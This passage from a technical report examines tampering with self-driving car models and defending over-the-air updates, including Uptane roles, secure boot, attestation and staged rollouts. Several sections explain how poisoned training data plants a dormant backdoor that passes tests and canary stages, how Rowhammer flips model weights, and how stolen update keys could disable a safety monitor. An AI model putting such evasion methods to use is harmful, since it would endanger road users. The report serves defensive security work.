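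Preprocessing is the code that prepares each camera image for the network, for example by resizing it. An attacker could change this code without changing the weights, so the hash of the weights would still be correct. Suppose the engineers showed that a detector works up to 80 metres, and the attacker halves the resolution of the images it receives. A pedestrian 40 metres away then covers as many pixels as one at 80 metres did before, so the detector's range falls to roughly 40 metres. The car needs about 65 metres to stop from 25 metres a second (56 mph), with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier.

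A car that checks its AI model files only during installation won't detect changes made later. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a check is missing, though it studies the AI models built into Apple's phones and other devices, not vehicles. On a virtual iPhone whose security restrictions they had removed, the researchers changed 16 bytes in the weight file of a small model that helps decide how to present suggestions. The model's answer flipped for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie.

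The researchers found no checksum, signature or other check on the weight file when the system loaded it. Apple seals the system's storage as a whole and verifies the seal at start-up, but once the researchers had suspended the seal, their edited file loaded normally. They conclude that checking each file's hash at loading time would have caught every harmful edit they made, with little loss of speed.

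This attack needs deep access to the device, and it doesn't show that any car has the same gap. But a car could have it if secure boot checks the program code but not the model's data files. The operator would then know that genuine software was running, but not which weights it was using.

### Corrupting weights in memory

To run a model, a computer copies the weights from storage into its working memory. An attacker can change that copy without changing the stored file. *BitHydra* (2025), which is about large language models, explains how an attacker could do this with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in the next row. The attacker has to run code on the same computer but doesn't need physical access to it. Rowhammer can work even on memory with common forms of error correction.

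Changing one bit can greatly change a weight. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes a compressed format that stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127, which the computer multiplies by a scale factor. If the stored number is 5, changing its lowest bit gives 4, which probably makes no difference, but changing its highest bit gives −123.

A few changed bits can ruin a model with millions of weights. According to *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), changing ten bits reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier and not a driving model, by 88.5%, and changing 17 reduced it by 98.2%. The method changes the bits that make a weight positive or negative, and the attacker needs no training data to choose them. If a car's model were damaged this severely, an operator would probably notice quickly because the car would recognise almost nothing, but that could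 be too late for a car already in traffic.

A subtler attack would change the model in the car's memory and leave the stored file intact. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier attack, OneFlip, put a backdoor into a neural network by changing a single bit. The altered copy would disappear when the car restarts and reloads the file. Investigators who examined the file after a crash would find the correct hash and might conclude that the car had been running the approved model.

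This attack is hard to repeat across a fleet. *ROBBIN* notes that small manufacturing differences give every memory chip its own pattern of bits that Rowhammer can change, so an attacker may have to study each car separately. Poisoning version 8 before the operator signs it affects all 10,000 cars and takes no more effort than it would for one.

### From laboratory attacks to cars on the road

Laboratory success rates don't translate directly into crashes, because a moving car takes many pictures of the same cone. If the mistakes were independent and the attack had to work on ten pictures in a row, a 57% success rate per picture would give an overall rate of only 0.4%. Mistakes in successive pictures of one cone are far from independent, so the real figure should lie between 0.4% and 57%, a range too wide to be very useful.

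The experiments also omit much of what a commercial robotaxi has. Shuai and colleagues used only a front camera, so no lidar data could contradict the prediction of an empty road. Independent runtime checks might also stop a car even when the main model is wrong. The attackers in these studies also had convenient access. Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the training data and knows which lane detector the victim will use, both of which would be difficult for an outsider.

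However, academic researchers work with small budgets and publish their methods. An attacker with more money could test the trigger on the operator's actual model, perhaps after copying the model from the update repository, and adjust the trigger until it worked reliably.

The model attacks described here were all research demonstrations, and none is a confirmed case of someone sending a malicious driving model to cars on public roads. Hoffnung and Hefetz came closest to demonstrating the complete attack, but they used a Raspberry Pi instead of a car. The DoFun malware reached real owners through an update system, but Kaspersky doesn't report that it changed a driving model. Accident reports may not show whether such an attack has happened, because an untriggered backdoor doesn't cause crashes.

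## Signing and verifying updates

If the operator signs every update with one private key, whoever steals that key can sign any software for all 10,000 cars.

### The trouble with a single key

*Securing Over the Air Updates Against Nation State Actors* (Cappos, 2017) points out that the signing key tends to end up on the update server or the build computers, because the company needs it for every release. Keeping the key offline, for example on a device in a safe, would avoid this. However, an operator also wants to choose software for each car according to its parts and to withdraw a faulty release immediately, and it is impractical to open a safe every time one of 10,000 cars requests instructions. According to *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, DeLong and Cappos, 2018), this need for up-to-date choices has led manufacturers towards systems that sign with a key stored on the server.

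The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes a solution that uses two repositories. The Image repository lists every approved file and uses offline keys. The Director repository tells each car which of those files to install and uses online keys. A computer that does Uptane's full set of checks installs a file only if both repositories have signed for it.

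Uptane adapts The Update Framework (TUF), a system for protecting ordinary software repositories. According to *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016), TUF aims to limit what an attacker gains from a break-in rather than prevent break-ins.

### Roles and thresholds

Each repository divides signing among four roles. A role is a person or machine that signs one kind of metadata, a small file that describes the updates. The last column gives the numbers Uptane's deployment guide suggests for the Image repository.

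| Role | What its signed file contains | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each software file | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot file | 1 of 2 |

Every metadata file also has its own version number and an expiry date.

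The number of signatures needed is the threshold. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any particular key in a year. With a single key, there is a 5% chance that the attacker can sign software. If a signature needs three of four keys and the thefts are independent, the chance is

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. Thefts may not be independent, though. If all four keys are in the same safe, one burglary is enough, so the people who hold them should keep them in different places. A high threshold also makes it easier for the operator to lock itself out. With five of eight root keys required, losing four of them would leave the operator unable to sign a new root file.

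The root role matters most because it can replace the keys of the other roles. A car accepts a new root file only if it is signed with enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones, so an attacker who steals a targets key can't use it to take over the root role.

The Director's timestamp, snapshot and targets roles may each use a single key. More keys wouldn't help, because they would all be on the same server and an attacker who controlled it could use every one. The Director's root keys stay offline.

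The Image repository can also delegate some of its signing. For example, the company that makes the brake controller could sign the controller's software itself. The delegation specifies which files the company may sign, so someone who steals the company's key can't use it to sign a pedestrian detector.

### Version 8 on its way to a car

Suppose the hypothetical operator uses Uptane, with each car's telematics unit as the primary, the computer that downloads and checks updates for the whole car. The driving computer and brake controller are secondaries, which get their files from the primary.

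Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues assume that each ECU has exactly one image, a package containing all the files the ECU needs. The operator therefore puts the version 8 weights, the preprocessing code, the detection threshold, the calibration and the new planner into one image for the driving computer. Anyone who wants to pair the new detector with the old planner has to change the image, which changes its hash.

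Three people with targets keys compare the image's hash with the one in the safety approval. They sign a file that lists the image's name, size and hash, the type of computer it is for, and a release counter that increases with each release. The operator uploads everything to the Image repository. According to the deployment guide, this repository might change every two weeks or every month, so collecting three signatures each time is manageable.

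That night, a parked car sends the Director a vehicle version manifest, which lists the software on all its computers. Each computer contributes a signed report with:

- its own identifier
- the name, length and hash of its installed image
- any attack it has detected
- the latest time it knows
- a number that changes each time, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

The Director compares the manifest with its database. The Director should refuse the request if a computer is missing or a signature is wrong. Otherwise, it selects images that work together and signs instructions that apply only to this car and list the serial number of the computer that should install each image.

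The primary then goes through the following steps, which Uptane sets out in its standard:

1. It gets the current time from a secure source.
2. It checks the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files, in that order.
3. If there is something new to install, it checks the same four files from the Image repository.
4. It confirms that both targets files give the same name, length and hash for version 8.
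5. It downloads the image and checks the length and hash.

The driving computer repeats the checks on copies it gets from the primary, so an attacker who has taken over the telematics unit still can't make the driving computer accept a different model. After installing version 8, the driving computer signs a new report, and the Director can identify the installed image from the next manifest.

According to *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard*, it is also much safer for the computers to reach the internet through a gateway than directly.

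### Which check stops which attack

| Check | Delivery attack it addresses |
|---|---|
| Enough valid signatures, and a matching hash | Altering the image or supplying a new one |
| Expiry date compared with a secure clock | Freezing a car on an old version |
| Metadata version number no lower than before | Rollback by resending old metadata |
| Release counter no lower than before | Rollback ordered through a compromised Director |
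| Snapshot version numbers match the targets files | Mixing metadata from different releases |
| Hardware identifier matches the computer | Installing an image meant for other hardware |
| Limit on the size of a download | Filling a computer's storage |
| Monitoring of download speed | Slowing an update to a trickle |
| Vehicle version manifest | Installing only some parts of a release |
| Encryption of the image (optional) | Reading the update |

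Some of these checks can detect an attack but not prevent it. If an attacker blocks new software for the brake controller, the operator can see from the manifest that the car has a mixture of software versions, but only after this has happened.

No check can deliver an update that an attacker has blocked. The deployment guide suggests that the Director's timestamp, snapshot and targets files should expire after about a day. If an attacker keeps sending yesterday's files, the car discards them once they expire and reports a possible freeze attack. But the car still has version 7, and Uptane does not require a car with expired metadata to stop driving, so the operator has to add that rule.

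The expiry check also needs a clock that an attacker can't set. The deployment guide warns against using GPS for this, because fake GPS signals are common and the civilian signal has no protection. A robotaxi probably already has a GPS receiver, so this is an easy mistake to make.

The release counter lets a car distinguish the operator's rollbacks from an attacker's. If version 8 turns out to be worse than version 7, the people with the offline keys can sign new metadata that gives the unchanged version 7 file a counter of 9. An attacker who controls only the Director can't sign this metadata. Rolling back in an emergency is slower this way, because the operator has to bring three key holders together. Uptane's guide recommends this method because it is more secure than leaving the counters unchanged, though more cumbersome.

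### Partial verification

Some secondaries are too weak for full verification, so Uptane allows them to do partial verification. At a minimum, such a computer gets the time and checks one metadata file, the Director's targets file. It does not check the Image repository's metadata.

To exploit this, an attacker needs the Director's targets key and a way to send messages on the car's internal network. If the brake controller does only partial verification, the attacker can sign instructions for malicious brake software and send both directly to the controller. This bypasses the primary, which would have rejected the software because the Image repository doesn't list it. The controller finds a valid signature and a matching hash, and installs the software.

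This attack is harder than using a stolen key in a system with only one key, because the attacker also needs access to each car's internal network. But the key is kept online, so it is one of the easier keys to steal. In the audit that Kaspersky described, researchers got from a manufacturer's servers to the internal network through the telematics unit. An attacker who could repeat that across a fleet would have both the key and the network access.

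A partial-verification computer also can't replace a stolen key securely over the air, because it doesn't normally process root files. The deployment guide therefore recommends full verification wherever possible. In a robotaxi, every computer that can steer, brake or accelerate should use it. If a brake controller is too weak for full verification, updating it only in a workshop may be safer.

### What an attacker can do with stolen keys

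The table covers the case where the operator uses release counters and hardware identifiers in both repositories and the attacker can intercept traffic between the car and the servers.

| What the attacker holds | What the attacker can do | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No keys | Block updates, delay them, or read them if they aren't encrypted | Installing their own software |
| The primary's reporting key | Send false reports about what the car has installed | Installing their own software |
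| The Director's online keys | Choose any allowed combination of genuine images, including untested ones | On full-verification computers: new software, images with a lower release counter, and images for other hardware |
| The Director's targets key and access to the car's internal network | Install any software on a partial-verification computer | Installing their own software on a full-verification computer |
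| The Image repository's keys, but none of the Director's | Add malicious software to the list of approved files | Making a car install it, unless the Director selects it |
| The Director's online keys, the Image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys, and a supplier's keys | Install any software on computers whose images that supplier signs | Installing their own software on other full-verification computers |
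| All keys except the root keys | Install any software on any computer that Uptane updates | Preventing the operator from replacing the stolen keys |
| Both repositories' root keys | Replace all the other keys and install anything | Nothing |

Theft of the Director's online keys would undermine a safety case even if every computer did full verification, because the attacker could combine the new image for the driving computer with an old one for the brakes. The release counter wouldn't prevent this if the old brake image was already installed.

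The deployment guide describes a more serious risk from the Image repository, warning that an attacker with its keys could tamper with images undetected and run any software. A car would compare the altered image with the hash from the Director, so the warning presumably assumes that the Director would pick up the altered version as if it were genuine. To prevent that, the operator should take the Director's hashes from the approval record, not from the Image repository.

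### Recovering from a theft

If somebody steals the Director's online keys, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that revokes the stolen keys. Full-verification computers can receive this file over the air. The deployment guide still recommends updating every car by hand, because a mechanic can then check what the attacker did and because partial-verification computers can't change keys remotely. If the hypothetical operator's depots can inspect 200 cars a day, the whole fleet will take 50 days.

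After a break-in at the Image repository, the operator also has to restore the files from an offline backup. The cars don't check for a new Image root file unless the Director has something for them to install, so the guide recommends sending a dummy update that only changes a version number.

The operator should rehearse these steps before it needs them. Otherwise, it might discover only during an attack that, for example, four of the eight root-key holders have left the company.

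### Formal analysis of Uptane

A formal analysis describes a system mathematically and uses software to search for every way it can fail. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues used this method to check eight properties, such as that a computer never accepts software written by an attacker. They tested each property under nine sets of assumptions about the attacker, from no attacker to one with the Image repository's root keys, which gave 72 cases.

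The analysis first used a program called Tamarin to determine which messages an attacker could forge or resend. It added the results to a model of the update process, then used a second program, Kind 2, to search for sequences of events that violated a property. It reached an answer in 69 of the 72 cases and found five known attacks and six new weaknesses.

The study focused on computers that do only partial verification. It found that an attacker without any keys can't get these computers to accept the attacker's own software, even from inside the car's network. One unresolved case is whether such an attacker could roll a computer back to an older version of its software.

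The analysis also confirmed the weakness of partial verification. Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker inside the network needs only the Director's keys to install malicious software. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need the Image repository's targets keys.

In a new freeze attack, the attacker blocks the messages a computer uses to set its clock. The clock then falls behind, so expired metadata still looks valid. The standard doesn't clearly require the computer to abandon the update in this situation, and the deployment guide is inconsistent about whether to continue or stop.

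Another attack is possible when an operator leaves out options that the standard recommends but doesn't require. If the operator doesn't increase the metadata version numbers and omits the release counters, an attacker without any keys can perform a rollback. A manufacturer might omit both for a harmless reason, such as wanting to switch freely between two nearly identical images. An operator that claims in a safety case that its cars use Uptane should therefore list the options it has turned on.

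The Uptane standards body acknowledged the findings. Version 2.1 of the standard fixed two attacks in which an attacker resends an old manifest. The freeze attack was still under discussion when Lorch and colleagues wrote their paper.

These results apply to the design. The analysis assumes perfect cryptography and doesn't examine any carmaker's code, where a programmer could forget a check. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes work by Mukherjee and colleagues that is closer to the code. They verified security properties of an Uptane client running on a Raspberry Pi in OP-TEE, an environment that the processor isolates from other software.

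### How widely carmakers use it

There is little public evidence about the adoption of Uptane. Uptane's *Securing Software Updates for Automobiles* claims that several major carmakers have adopted the framework and that it will reach millions of vehicles, but doesn't name the carmakers and describes the industry as secretive. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) also reports that adoption has grown since 2016. *Uptane* (2025), an entry in a directory of standards, lists the project as active.

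The best-known public example is Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system for cars. Lorch and colleagues list Toyota, Honda, Ford and Mercedes among its users. But they found that its version of Uptane leaves out core parts of the standard, including some of the metadata checks. They knew of no complete implementation that was freely available, and the project's own sample code follows an obsolete version of the standard.

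None of these sources reports how many cars run every check. A company's statement that it uses Uptane is therefore only weak evidence that its cars are protected against a stolen Director key. A regulator or customer could learn more by asking which of the car's computers do full verification, where the keys are kept, and when somebody last tested the checks with forged metadata.

### Secure boot and key storage in the car

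Uptane checks a file when a computer installs it. It doesn't prevent an attacker from breaking into the driving computer later and replacing the model's weights. Secure boot runs a check each time the computer starts.

Start-up begins with a small program that the chip's manufacturer makes impossible to change. Each program checks the signature of the next before running it, until the driving software is running. If someone replaces one of the later programs with one that lacks a valid signature, the next start-up fails.

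The chain has to include the AI model's weights and settings as well as the program code. Hashing everything takes little time. At one gigabyte a second, a four-gigabyte model takes four seconds. The computer can also divide the file into blocks and check each one as it loads.

Secure boot needs its own protection against rollback. A car with A/B partitions can switch back to the old version without downloading anything, so Uptane's checks don't run. The usual remedy is to store a minimum version number that can only be increased. After an update from version 7 to version 8, for example, the operator should raise the minimum to 8 only once satisfied with the new version, because the car will then no longer start version 7.

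The public keys that begin the chain must be in hardware that an attacker can't rewrite. The private keys that a car uses to sign its reports should be in a chip that produces signatures without revealing the key. Under the deployment guide, operators can keep an offline key in, for example, a specialised security device or on a USB stick in a safe deposit box, as long as nobody can reach the key from the repository.

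### Remote attestation of the running model

Secure boot protects the car but doesn't show the operator which AI model the car is running. The vehicle version manifest provides that information, but each computer in the car reports on itself. The deployment guide notes that an attacker who controls a computer's key can send false reports.

Remote attestation uses hardware to make such false reports harder. While the driving computer starts, a security chip records the hashes of the programs and the model. The operator later sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes. The number is new each time, so an attacker can't reuse an earlier valid response. The operator then compares the hashes with those of the validated configuration, including the weights, threshold, preprocessing code and calibration.

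The attestation result describes the model at the time the computer loaded it. If an attacker later uses Rowhammer to change bits in memory, the recorded hash stays the same, so an attestation from the morning is weaker evidence about a crash that evening. The computer could hash the weights again while the car is parked between trips, but it would need trustworthy software to do so and could still miss a short-lived change.

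*zk-ScalHard* (2026) proposes hardware-based attestation for OTA updates and criticises Uptane's manifest because it grows with the number of computers in the car. This seems a minor problem for the example fleet. If a car has 100 computers and each sends a one-kilobyte report, the manifest is 100 kilobytes, whereas a model update can be gigabytes. The manifest's size might matter more to a carmaker with millions of cars that each report several times a day.

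### Provenance before signing

Uptane excludes attacks on the build system and malware inside a trusted package from its scope. If an attacker replaces a model's weights between testing and signing, Uptane will deliver the replacement to every car.

Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made. For version 8, it would include the hashes of the training code, dataset, starting model and finished weights. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework grades how far others can trust such a record. The first build level requires only that the record exist. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and from the signing key, so an engineer who can start a build still can't forge its record.

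Another framework, in-toto, covers the whole sequence of steps. The operator signs a plan specifying who may carry out each step and which files each step should receive from the one before. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. An inspector can check that no files changed between steps. This could catch the swapped weights, because the hash recorded after testing wouldn't match the hash recorded at the start of packaging. The Uptane community has approved Scudo, an addition that brings in-toto's checks into the update process.

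A model needs this chain because its hash can change for legitimate reasons. For example, after one team trains a model, another might compress it to fit the car's computer, which changes its hash. A signature on the original file doesn't help verify the compressed file unless a record links the two.

Checking a build by repeating it on a second machine is much harder for a model than for ordinary software. Graphics processors may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can change the final weights. Two training runs can therefore produce different hashes even if nobody tampers with either, so the operator has to rely more on the record of how the model was trained.

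### Model signing and component lists

Model signing applies code signing to the files that make up a model. The training team hashes the weights, settings and other files, and signs the list of hashes. The Uptane signature protects these files during delivery, but the training team's signature also protects them earlier, while they sit in a model registry or move between teams. The driving computer can check the files against the same signed list whenever it loads the model.

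A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a release. For a model, it should also include the datasets, the starting model and the compression tools. Formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX have fields for this. The list helps the operator respond to an attack, but doesn't block one. If a supplier admits that an employee altered labels in March, the operator can use the list to find every model trained on that data. Without it, the operator might have to suspect all its models.

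These records depend on honest and competent people. Someone can sign an incomplete list, and an attacker who controls the build service at the right moment may be able to produce a convincing record for a malicious file. Dividing control of the build, the tests and the release among different people helps, because an attacker then has to deceive or compromise all of them.

### An authentic update can be unsafe

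Suppose an employee poisoned 1% of the training clips before the operator trained version 8. The provenance record correctly identifies the dataset, which includes the poisoned clips. The tests don't contain the trigger, so version 8 passes. Three people sign it, and both repositories list the same hash. Each car installs it, secure boot accepts it, and remote attestation confirms that all 10,000 cars are running exactly the model the operator approved.

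Verification can establish a file's origin (who approved it) and its integrity (that nobody has changed it since), but not that the model will stop for a pedestrian. An update can therefore pass every check and still leave the cars dangerous, whether the flaw was deliberate or an honest mistake. Stricter signature checks, for example, wouldn't have prevented any of Waymo's collisions with gates and chains.

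An operator can still use signatures to connect a file to its safety evidence. The test team could sign a statement listing the hash of the version 8 image, the tests it passed, the results, and the hardware and driving conditions the tests covered. The Director could release only images that have such a statement. This would prevent somebody from signing an untested model by accident, and an attacker would also need the test team's key.

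That signed statement would strongly support the claim that the cars run the software the engineers tested, but it would not help show that the tests were good enough. If nobody tested the detector on a person with a green umbrella, the car may hit such a person even though the statement is accurate.

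## Limiting the harm from a bad update in the fleet

Suppose version 8 passes every signature check but is harmful because an employee poisoned the training data or the engineers made an honest mistake. The operator then depends on controls that limit the damage after release. Honest mistakes are a good guide to how well these controls work, because manufacturers have to report safety defects to regulators.

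### The Jeep update of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The update changed the telematics unit's software, after which the unit sometimes failed to communicate properly with a processor in the hybrid drive system. The processor could then reset and cut drive power without warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles.

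The Stack's *Jeep software update bricks vehicles leaves owners stranded* quotes an owner, Stephen Gutowski, who accepted the update at home on Friday night. The next morning he drove his Jeep about half a mile around his parking lot before it lost power and would not go back into drive. Another owner lost power at low speed near home, and others wrote online about Jeeps stopping on highways.

Installing updates only when a car is parked wouldn't have prevented this. The rule stops software from changing during a drive, but it doesn't detect faults, and some faults appear only when the car moves. A robotaxi operator could add a short drive around the depot before each car returns to service. Gutowski's half-mile drive was in effect such a test, and it revealed the fault.

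Jeep cancelled the update the day it went out, according to a post by a customer support representative. On Saturday the same representative was still telling owners who saw the installation prompt to keep deferring it, presumably because some vehicles had already downloaded the file. Immediately before activating a release, a car should therefore check with the server that the release is still approved.

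On 14 October the regulator told the manufacturer that it had received more than 200 complaints. By the next day the company knew of 69 field reports and 111 customer assistance records that might be related, but no accidents or injuries. Gutowski's Jeep had received a fix over the air on Sunday. The recall report describes only an interim correction through a "backend policy". FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) shows that dealers still couldn't sell the affected vehicles on 23 October because the final remedy wasn't ready.

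### What a 1% first stage can detect

The hypothetical operator's canary group of 100 cars is 1% of its fleet and drives 20,000 miles a day. If a new version has one serious crash per 1,000 miles, the expected number of serious crashes is 20 a day in the canary group, compared with 2,000 a day if the whole fleet ran that version. The first crash in the canary group would occur after about 72 minutes on average. The operator should pause the rollout at that point, because a version as safe as version 7 would have only a 0.2% chance of a serious crash in the group on any given day.

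Smaller increases in the crash rate take much longer to detect. If we expect λ crashes a day in the first stage, the chance of at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−λt), which reaches 95% when λt is about 3.

| Serious-crash rate with version 8 | Expected crashes a day, first stage | Time for a 95% chance of at least one | Expected crashes a day, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 20 | 3.6 hours | 2,000 |
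| 1 per 10,000 miles | 2 | 1.5 days | 200 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 0.2 | 15 days | 20 |
| 1 per million miles | 0.02 | 150 days | 2 |

In the last row, version 8 is ten times as dangerous as version 7, but the first stage would have to last five months before a crash became likely. Even then, a crash would be weak evidence that version 8 is more dangerous, since version 7 would have a 26% chance of one in the same period.

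Waiting can also lead to serious crashes if version 8 is a repair. If it fixes the fault in the earlier example, which adds 1.8 serious crashes a day across the fleet, holding it at 1% for 15 days allows about 27 crashes that a full release would have prevented.

The operator can detect a bad update sooner by counting events that are more common than crashes. Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest automated monitors that halt a rollout when updated cars show a statistically significant difference from the others. Suppose cars normally brake hard once per 1,000 miles, which adds up to 20 times a day across all the cars in the first stage. That count would usually vary by four or five by chance, so a jump to 40 would stand out within a day. The operator should also investigate a sudden drop, because a car that fails to detect pedestrians may brake less often.

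Another recommendation is to turn a new model on gradually by city, weather or time of day. This limits the damage, but the first stage only provides evidence about the conditions it includes, so running the model on a hundred cars in Phoenix in June won't show how it handles snow.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023) describes an obvious fault that Rivian noticed within two hours. A November 2023 update disrupted the infotainment system, including the defroster controls, and Rivian cancelled it after 1,463 vehicles had installed it. Electrek reports that Rivian had tested the correct build for over a month but sent out a different one, with the wrong certificate. The claim that the released build is equivalent to the tested one can therefore fail without an attacker.

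### Why a dormant backdoor gives no warning

A fault can also appear only under rare conditions. Volvo released new brake software on 25 April 2025. If a driver coasted downhill for at least 100 seconds in certain driving modes without touching the brake pedal, the car could lose all braking when the driver then pressed it, according to the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). Volvo's amended version shortens this to 90 seconds and lists three accidents, with no injuries. Volvo received the first customer report on 13 May and reproduced the fault on 11 June, 47 days after the release.

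Nobody designed that fault to escape detection, but an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs during the first stage, such as a date two months away.

Until that date, cars with the backdoor crash at the normal rate. The chance that the first stage goes 30 days without a serious crash is e^(−0.06), or about 94%, whether or not version 8 has a backdoor. A month without a serious crash is therefore no evidence against a backdoor, and extending the stage to six weeks or doubling the number of cars wouldn't change this. If the operator then releases version 8 to everyone, the 2,000 crashes a day begin on the chosen date.

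Engineers could set the clocks forward on a few test cars, which might expose a trigger that depends on the date but not one that depends on a place or an object. The operator could also keep a fifth of the fleet on version 7. The attack would still cause 1,600 crashes a day, but the operator could withdraw the affected cars and continue the service with the other 2,000.

### Comparing version 8 with version 7

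While version 8 runs in shadow mode, version 7 still drives, and the car can record where the two disagree. This can reveal a dangerous model from the first mile without putting anyone at risk. Bhattacharjee and Shi would judge the new model on measures such as safety events, compliance with traffic rules and response time.

Harmful differences are difficult to find because engineers want version 8 to differ from version 7. At ten scenes a mile, 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day encounter 200,000 scenes. If the models disagree on 1% of them, somebody has to review 2,000 disagreements a day. The one-in-a-million trigger from the earlier example would add one more disagreement every five days.

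The operator could continue the comparison after the release by running version 7 in the background. The car would slow down whenever version 7 detected a pedestrian that version 8 didn't. This could catch a backdoor within a fraction of a second, the first time anyone used it. It would fail if version 7 had learned from the same poisoned data, or if the attacker could change the code that compares the two. The car would also need enough computing power to run both models, and it would brake for some of version 7's false alarms. Those false alarms may be one reason the operator replaced version 7.

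### Why a monitor needs its own keys

A safety monitor is a simple program that checks what the driving software is doing and can override it. For example, it might brake whenever the lidar detects something solid in the car's path at less than a safe stopping distance. This rule doesn't depend on whether the object is a pedestrian or why version 8 ignored it, so it can work even when the cause is a backdoor that no test revealed. The monitor has to act quickly, because at 15 metres a second every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance. It also can't prevent every crash, and a lidar rule like this one won't help much with a truck about to run a red light.

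Suppose the monitor prevents 99% of the crashes that version 8 would cause, reducing the rate from one per 1,000 miles to one per 100,000. If the monitor gets its updates from the same servers, signed with the same keys, an attacker who can replace the driving model can also replace the monitor or set its braking distance to zero, which is the common-cause failure described earlier. The monitor would then prevent no crashes. Even if only one attacker in ten did this, the monitor would prevent 89% of crashes on average, and 11 times as many would happen.

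A monitor on a separate computer isn't independent if both computers trust the same keys. Bhattacharjee and Shi advise switching to a conservative controller when the model leaves its safe limits, which is good advice only if the controller doesn't arrive in the same update package as the model.

A more independent monitor would have its own signing keys, held by different people, and would accept updates only through a cable at the depot. It would read the lidar directly, because version 8's preprocessing could hide an obstacle from it, and it would have its own connection to the brakes. However, fixing a flaw in the monitor would take 50 days, as long as inspecting every car after a key theft, so the monitor should be simple enough to need very few updates.

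### Detecting abnormal behaviour

Intrusion detection looks for unusual activity in a car's computers and networks, such as a telematics unit that suddenly sends commands to the engine. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, Medam (2026) argues that most existing systems only raise an alarm and leave the response to people or separate rules. Most also monitor only one vehicle, so they miss patterns across a fleet.

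Medam proposes screening the safety messages that vehicles broadcast to one another ten times a second. A car would have 10 milliseconds to accept, drop or quarantine a message, or to pass it to a roadside computer. The roadside computer would then have 50 milliseconds to compare reports from several vehicles. These times are untested design targets.

The proposal avoids dropping doubtful messages because one of them might be a real emergency warning. False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. If each of the 10,000 robotaxis received 200 messages a second and wrongly flagged one in a million, the fleet would have two false alarms every second.

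This kind of detection is a weak defence against a bad update. Medam excludes supply-chain attacks on ECU software, and a backdoored model can cause a crash with steering commands that look normal on the car's network. The proposed system would send new detection models to vehicles from the cloud, so an attacker who controlled that channel could also replace the detector. The operator is more likely to notice a pattern across the fleet, such as cars in five cities swerving in the same minute, but only after the attack has begun.

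### Recovery and rollback protection

A car with A/B partitions can return to version 7 in about the time it takes to restart. It can detect for itself that version 8 won't start, and Bhattacharjee and Shi propose that it also switch back if its readings cross a set limit after activation. But if version 8 starts normally and the readings look fine, it stays in place even if the car drives badly. Some controllers also have no room for a second copy. In *Patchlings*, Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026) consider A/B partitions impractical for small controllers because the partitions double the storage needed.

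To recover from a faulty version 8 by returning to version 7, the car has to accept an older version, which rollback protection is meant to block. If the operator leaves the minimum version at 7, an attacker can also return the car to version 7 and its flaws. The attacker might not even need to send a file. If the car switches back automatically after three failed starts, an attacker only has to make version 8 crash three times. Raising the minimum to 8 prevents these attacks, but the operator can then no longer return the car to version 7.

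The right time to raise the minimum depends on why the operator replaced version 7. If version 8 is just a better detector, leaving version 7 available for months does little harm. Volvo's experience is a reason to wait, because automatically raising the minimum 30 days after the release would have locked out the earlier brake software 17 days before engineers reproduced the fault. But if attackers already know how to exploit a security flaw in version 7, leaving it available is a risk every day.

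A third option is to replace version 8 with something newer. Rivian did this in 2023 by releasing a corrected update two days after the faulty one, and every affected vehicle had it within another four days. The robotaxi operator could prepare by taking version 7, fixing only the security flaw, and testing and signing the result as version 9. Cars could then return to version 7's model without lowering the minimum version. This means testing two releases instead of one, which seems worthwhile for software that steers a car. Version 9 doesn't help if the operator no longer trusts the keys or servers needed to deliver it.

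Fixing the last cars can take a long time. Carscoops reports that about a month after Volvo's recall, roughly 1,000 owners still hadn't installed the brake fix. That was about 9% of the 11,469 affected vehicles.

### Patching a small controller while it runs

Liu and colleagues designed Patchlings to repair small controllers, such as those for brakes, without replacing all their software. It uses hotpatching, which changes part of a program while the rest keeps running. They say an ordinary update to such a controller often needs months of retesting, partly because a small change can affect the timing of everything else.

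Developers have to build Patchlings into the controller's software beforehand by adding a check for a patch at the start of each function (a block of code that does one job). A patch can run before the original code or replace it, and it applies only to the tasks that need it. Each task has some spare time in its schedule, and a patch uses part of it, so the task still meets its deadline. The aim is to limit retesting to the affected tasks.

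The controller writes each new patch into empty memory and then writes the entry that points to it, so a power cut can't leave the controller running an incomplete patch.

The researchers tested the system on a car-grade circuit board with two small operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr. The times are in microseconds, or millionths of a second.

| Measurement | FreeRTOS | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
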